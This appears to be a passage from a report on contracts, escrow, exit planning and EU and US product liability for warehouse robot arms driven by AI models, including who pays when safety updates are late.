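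The contract should record each arm's FCC identification number and have the seller confirm that the FCC authorised that model before 28 July 2026. An arm built before that date doesn't qualify unless its model was also authorised by then. The maker should also promise to file any paperwork an update needs, to apply for further relief in time, and to tell the warehouse by mid-2028 whether updates can continue. If they can't, the warehouse will want a fully tested final version installed before the end of 2028.

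Replacing the fleet may be difficult too. The warehouse can buy more of the same authorised arms, but a new foreign model needs approval from the Department of War. Makers must apply by 1 January 2028 and include a plan for manufacturing in the United States.

### Escrow and what it can rescue

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a copy of the vendor's software and releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, usually the vendor's insolvency. Buyers have used escrow for ordinary source code for decades. For a robot model, the vendor has to deposit more material, and what it includes depends on what the buyer wants to be able to do with it.

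| Purpose | What the third party must hold |
|---|---|
| Run the model | The weights, the program that runs them, the settings that turn outputs into joint movements, exact software versions and a description of the computer |
| Install it on the arms | The means to sign packages, or a way to replace the arms' old keys |
| Repair one behaviour | Weights in a form suitable for training, the fine-tuning scripts, the recorded demonstrations and the agreed tests |
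| Retrain the base model | The original training data and the right to use it, the data-preparation and training programs, and access to enough computers |

A repair firm that has only the weights can't retrain the model from scratch, because the weights don't contain a usable copy of the training recordings. With the right programs, the firm could still fine-tune the model on new bottle demonstrations. But if somebody had poisoned the original data, the surest remedy would be to remove the bad recordings and train again, which the firm could not do without the data.

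Retraining the model would also take a bigger computer than running it. A model with 3 billion weights takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, or 48 gigabytes, not counting the images. The computer that runs an arm therefore probably can't retrain its model. Copies on robots may also have rounded weights to save memory, which makes them a poor starting point for further training.

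Vendors have good reasons to refuse. The weights of a VLA may account for most of the company's value, and a leaked copy can't be recalled. Anyone who obtained them could remove safety limits or search for camera images that make the model move dangerously, and the results might work against every other customer's robots. The parties can reduce these risks by encrypting the deposit, splitting the key between two organisations, and releasing the model only to a named repair firm for use on these 40 arms. A leak would still be possible, so a vendor with many customers may reasonably prefer to promise a long support period.

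The conditions for releasing the deposit should cover more than the vendor's insolvency. Google was financially healthy when it withdrew its robotics previews, so a clause limited to insolvency would not have helped their users. The warehouse should also require release if the vendor ends support without a replacement that passes the agreed tests, or leaves a dangerous flaw unrepaired past the final deadline. Insolvency law can also interfere with the release. In the United States, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a customer keep its licence to certain intellectual property, and its rights under a related escrow agreement, even if the bankrupt vendor's trustee rejects the contract. Other countries protect customers less reliably.

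Someone also has to test the deposit. For each new version, the escrow firm or an independent engineer should install it on a computer with nothing else installed, run a hundred recorded scenes, and compare the proposed movements with those of the robot arms in use. If the test reveals a problem such as a missing settings file, it is easy to fix while the vendor's engineers are still available.

For this warehouse, escrow is most useful with the integrator. NVIDIA's base weights are public, so the integrator only has to save a copy, and Google is very unlikely to deposit its planner. The fine-tuned weights, demonstrations and tests were made for this project, and a small integrator is more likely to fail than either vendor. If the warehouse holds its own copies and the right to use them, it may not need an escrow firm.

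### Moving to a substitute

An exit plan should name a substitute for each model and explain how to switch to it. Once a year, the integrator can run a candidate substitute for the planner in the background. The candidate receives the same images and orders as the working planner, but the software only records its proposals. If the two disagree on 1 percent of a day's 20,000 tasks, people have 200 cases to examine. Some will be harmless differences in the order of work, and the rest will show what the integrator would have to fix before switching.

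This trial, like a replay of recorded images, misses errors that build up, so the substitute still needs the agreed tests and a staged release. The substitute should also come from another vendor or run on the warehouse's own computers, since two hosted models from one firm could become unavailable on the same day.

The plan should include a slower way to work if no substitute is ready. The arms might follow a fixed list of shelves while people handle unusual orders. The integrator can rehearse this by blocking the planner for an hour on a quiet morning. Each arm should finish or put down what it is carrying, park and wait for the fixed list.

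### Retiring a model or a robot

An arm doesn't become dangerous as soon as support ends, so the warehouse could reasonably keep using an unsupported VLA if the protective stop still has support, the network is closed to outsiders and the staff keep counting failures. It should decide in advance when it would stop using the model, because another month with the old fleet will look cheap compared with buying a new one. For example, it could stop if a known flaw might seriously injure someone and no tested protection controls it, or if a part fails and nobody can replace it without changing how the arm moves.

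When an arm leaves service, the integrator should cancel its network passwords and signing rights and erase the camera recordings stored on it. An arm sold with working credentials could give its next owner a way into the warehouse's network. The warehouse should keep the version records and incident reports, because an injury claim may arrive years later.

If the warehouse sells the arm to another business, the buyer needs to know its model version, its known faults and the date support ends or ended. The licence may not allow the model to be transferred with the arm. In that case, the warehouse is selling the arm without its VLA, and should say so before the buyer uses the arm with a different VLA.

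## Who pays when an update duty is broken

Suppose a robot arm drops a heavy box on a visiting truck driver's foot because of a flaw that should have been fixed a month earlier. The warehouse then stops all 40 arms for ten days. The driver can claim for the injury under product liability law, even from firms the driver has no contract with. The warehouse's claim for lost work depends almost entirely on its own contract.

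### The driver's claim in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left a robot first sold that day under neither directive, because the old one covers only products sold before then.

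Software now counts as a product under EU law. The recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, add that this applies whether the software is on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. They exclude mere information and source code from the definition of a product and don't mention model weights. A court would very probably treat a VLA that moves a robot's arms as software, but no court can have ruled on this yet.

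A hosted planner can count as a component of the robot, because the Directive treats any digital service that a product needs for one of its functions as a component. The integrator is responsible for the service if it built it in or agreed to its use. The integrator could therefore be liable for a defect in Google's standard planner, which the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover. A product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may also be defective, so the arms need to park safely if the planner becomes unavailable.

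If the model is defective, the driver can claim the full amount from either its vendor or the integrator. If the vendor is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. The vendor can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the robot's design, or that the base model was probably sound when supplied and the integrator's fine-tuning introduced the fault.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new Directive removes that defence for software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. It is then liable for harm caused by a faulty update or by the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety". The recitals discuss missing updates mainly as a security problem, but the article is broad enough to cover a robot arm that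 reaches into an occupied aisle because it lacks a safety update.

This is not a duty to supply updates, and a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective. An integrator can keep a sound old model running for years. But the integrator remains exposed to liability if it stops fixing a dangerous model in year four while it still has access to the robot arms.

A manufacturer also escapes liability if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. Knowledge about robot models is growing quickly. If researchers show in the third year that a certain parcel label makes the model swing an arm, the integrator can hardly use this defence for an accident in the fourth year.

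Liability normally ends ten years after the product is sold, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. For an arm that works for 12 years, liability therefore normally ends while the arm is still in use, unless a substantial modification starts a new period. Such a modification, which can be a software update, may also bring an arm sold before December 2026 under the new rules. If the warehouse's own engineers make the modification, the warehouse may be liable as a manufacturer.

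No contract can limit or exclude any of this liability toward the injured person. NVIDIA's "as is" terms would not defeat the driver's claim.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software only if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. Charging nothing for the software isn't enough, so NVIDIA, which plans to sell support for GR00T, probably can't rely on the exemption. If the integrator uses a program that volunteers wrote, the volunteers are exempt and the integrator alone is liable for the program's defects.

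### Which countries have passed the new rules

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 states by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

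Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and that it was published on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

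A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. A driver injured in a country that is late in putting the directive into national law may therefore have to rely on the older law, where the status of software is less certain. National versions will also differ a little. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it for most products.

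### What the Directive leaves to the contract

The Directive gives rights only to natural persons, and it does not cover purely economic loss, damage to the defective product itself or damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The driver could therefore recover medical costs, lost wages and the price of a broken phone, but the warehouse could recover nothing under the Directive for crushed stock, a damaged robot arm or ten days without robots.

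The firms also have to settle who finally bears the driver's compensation. An integrator that has paid the driver can seek a contribution from the vendor under national law. The Directive expressly lets the integrator waive that right if the model comes from a micro or small enterprise, which helps start-ups that could not survive one large claim. It doesn't expressly allow the same for a large vendor. NVIDIA's licences go further than a waiver and require users to indemnify the company. National law probably determines whether a court would enforce that indemnity after NVIDIA has paid for a defect in its own model.

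### The position in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. An injured driver can generally sue the maker of a defective robot without a contract between them, but whether software on its own is a product is less settled. That question matters mainly if the driver sues the model vendor, because the robot arm is plainly a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas in its conversations. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide.

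Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every state has adopted, goods sold between businesses carry by default an implied promise that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. The seller, such as a robot integrator, can remove this promise with a conspicuous disclaimer or, usually, by selling "as is". It can also limit the buyer to repair or replacement. If the seller never manages the repair, that limited remedy may fail and the buyer can claim ordinary damages, but some courts would still enforce a separate clause excluding lost profits. Courts often apply these rules to software supplied with a machine, and less readily to a hosted service.

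A buyer can rarely use a negligence claim to recover losses that its contract doesn't cover. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered ships sued a turbine manufacturer over defects that had damaged only the turbines. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer was not liable in negligence or strict liability for repairs and lost income, because contract law covers a product's failure to perform. This was a maritime case, but most states follow a similar rule, with exceptions. A US warehouse whose robot arms stopped working would therefore normally have to rely on its contract, although it might have a negligence claim if an arm destroyed other property.

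### What ten days without robots cost

Vendors commonly cap what they owe at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. The following invented figures compare such a cap with the cost of a stoppage. The integrator charges €150 per arm per month for the model and its support, or €72,000 a year in total. During the stoppage, the warehouse finds enough agency workers to handle 12,000 of the day's 20,000 items. Each worker handles 100 items an hour and costs €35 an hour. Each of the other 8,000 items costs the warehouse €2 in penalties and lost profit.

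| Loss | Calculation | Ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Agency workers | 120 hours × €35 × 10 | €42,000 |
| Late and lost orders | 8,000 items × €2 × 10 | €160,000 |
| Retesting the repaired model | Fixed estimate | €15,000 |
| Total | | €217,000 |

The cap would cover a third of this and run out during the fourth day of the stoppage. A promise to waive fees while the arms are down would be worth €2,000.

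Raising the cap may not help much if the contract also excludes lost profits and "indirect" losses, as many do. The warehouse would then probably be unable to recover the €160,000, whatever the cap, and could recover at most €57,000. It should negotiate that exclusion first, by listing the losses it expects to recover.

The buyer can recover even less from the vendor of the hosted planner. At a tenth of a cent per task, the planner costs €7,300 a year, so a liability cap of 12 months' fees would cover about 3 percent of the loss.

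A temporary protection is worth more here than most legal remedies. If it let the arms run safely at half speed and process 10,000 items a day, agency workers could handle the rest for €35,000 over the ten days, and no orders would be late.

### Remedies worth negotiating

Most AI vendors cap their own liability in their contracts. Olga Mack reported on Stanford Law School's CodeX blog in March 2025 that 88 percent of the AI vendors in the database of TermScout, a firm that rates contracts, did so, while 38 percent capped the customer's liability. These figures cover AI services in general and probably reflect vendors' opening offers more than the terms a determined customer can negotiate. They do not show how many vendors would accept a higher cap for safety duties alone.

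Fee credits suit small failures, such as a notice that arrives two days late. The contract should state that they are not the warehouse's only remedy. Otherwise, the vendor could miss every deadline and owe nothing more than fee credits.

The parties can agree on a fixed payment for each day of a stoppage, perhaps €10,000, so that they don't have to argue about each late order. Courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the likely harm, so the warehouse should keep the calculation behind it. If an update fails the agreed tests, the integrator should also pay for the next round of testing.

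A separate, higher cap can then apply to the duties to warn, protect and repair. A cap of five times the annual fees would be €360,000 here, enough to cover the ten-day stoppage. If the chance of such a stoppage were 2 percent a year, its average cost would be €4,340 a year, or 6 percent of the fees. The integrator would want more than that, because one bad model could stop all its customers at once, but the warehouse could start negotiating the price from that figure.

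The contract needs an indemnity for injuries to other people that is not subject to any liability cap. If the driver sued the warehouse over a flaw in the arms, the integrator would pay the warehouse's legal costs and any compensation it owed, except for harm the warehouse caused by its own breach. This protects the warehouse only if the integrator can pay, so the warehouse should ask for proof of insurance and read the exclusions. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the new liability for software.

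The warehouse should be able to suspend payment while the arms are stopped, and to end the contract after a serious missed deadline, for example when a dangerous flaw is still unrepaired 60 days after the repair was due. Ending the contract helps little if nobody will support the arms afterwards. If the 40 arms cost €50,000 each and the parties expected eight years of use, a buy-back after three years at five-eighths of the price, for the five unused years, would return €1.25 million.

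### When more than one firm is at fault

Suppose, for simplicity, that the vendor also does the fine-tuning. It promised a repaired model within 90 days of the first report but delivers it on day 110. The integrator has 14 days to validate and install it but takes 34 days, so the repair reaches the robot arms on day 144 instead of day 104.

| Accident | Why the old model was still running |
|---|---|
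| Day 100 | The repair was not yet due, so the claim depends on the temporary protection |
| Day 115 | Either firm's delay would have been enough |
| Day 130 | Only the two delays together were enough |

Each firm can truthfully argue that the accident on day 115 would have happened even if it had been on time. Courts in different countries have different ways of dealing with this. The contracts can avoid the problem by dividing the loss according to how many days late each firm was, which here means equally. The driver isn't bound by that division and can still claim the full loss from one of them.

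A warehouse that refuses an update should keep its claim if the new version failed an agreed test and the temporary protection, such as a speed limit, stayed in place. If it refused because December was busy, or switched off the speed limit to catch up on orders, it should bear the resulting loss.

The refusal may matter less to an injured employee. Under the Directive, a court can reduce compensation if the injured person negligently failed to install an update, but a warehouse worker doesn't make that decision. The employer's refusal is the act of a third party, as an attack would be, and such acts don't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective arm owes. Under the recitals, a manufacturer isn't liable if the only defect is a missing update that the owner declined to install, but a flaw in learned behaviour has often been in the arm since delivery. The integrator might therefore have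 to pay the worker and then claim from the warehouse, if the contract and national rules on workplace accidents allow it.

Who pays often depends on the version records and the times of notices. The parties need to know which model controlled the arm, when each firm learned of the flaw, when the warehouse received the fix with its test results, and what speed limit was in force. Suppose the integrator emails an urgent warning on Friday evening, nobody reads it, and the accident happens on Saturday. The warehouse is likely to be liable if the contract counts a notice as received when sent, but the integrator is likely to be liable if the contract requires a phone call to the shift leader for urgent flaws.

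Records also affect the driver's claim. Once the driver has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence. If the integrator fails to disclose it, the court will presume that the arm was defective. The court can also presume a defect that is likely but too difficult to prove, and the recitals list machine learning as a possible source of that difficulty. The integrator can rebut these presumptions, but it will need to show what the model did. It may be unable to do that if the vendor silently rerouted requests to another model.

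The firms should keep these records for longer than the five years the Machinery Regulation requires. If an arm is sold in January 2028, the driver could start a claim until January 2038. By then, the integrator could lawfully have deleted the safety software log for an upload made in 2029.

### Whether heavy liability makes robots safer

Unlike most product faults, a bad model update can reach every customer in the same week. If the planner's vendor had 1,000 customers like this warehouse and owed each €217,000, it would owe €217 million, about 30 times its yearly income from them. It might reasonably stop selling to robot firms, or forbid safety-critical use as Google already does. Something similar happened with small aircraft in the United States. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, blaming the cost of liability, and resumed production after Congress in 1994 barred most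 claims over older aircraft. Weak demand also played a part.

Heavy penalties for delay could also lead a vendor to release a patch before testing it properly. The Directive reduces this temptation by making manufacturers liable for harm from a bad update as well as from a missing one. A contract can do likewise by applying the same liability cap to both. It can also lower the daily payment while a tested temporary protection is working, so the vendor gains little by rushing.

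If remedies are weak, the warehouse carries a risk it can do little about. It can slow a robot arm down or stop using it, but it can't correct the base model. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. For a flaw in the base model, that is usually the vendor. For poor fine-tuning it is the integrator, and for an arm running at full speed after a warning it is the warehouse.

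European politicians disagree about whether the EU needs new AI liability rules. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in an October debate, and that one compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That argument is weaker for robots, because few of the Act's provisions currently apply to AI in machinery, and those that do don't entitle a warehouse to compensation for a stoppage.

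The fear that vendors will withdraw is a good argument against making them pay without limit for every customer's lost orders. It is a much weaker argument against liability for failing to pass on a known danger, because a warning costs the vendor little and the vendor may be the only one with the information. The warehouse could therefore accept a low cap on the vendor's liability for imperfect retraining and insist on a much higher one for failure to warn.
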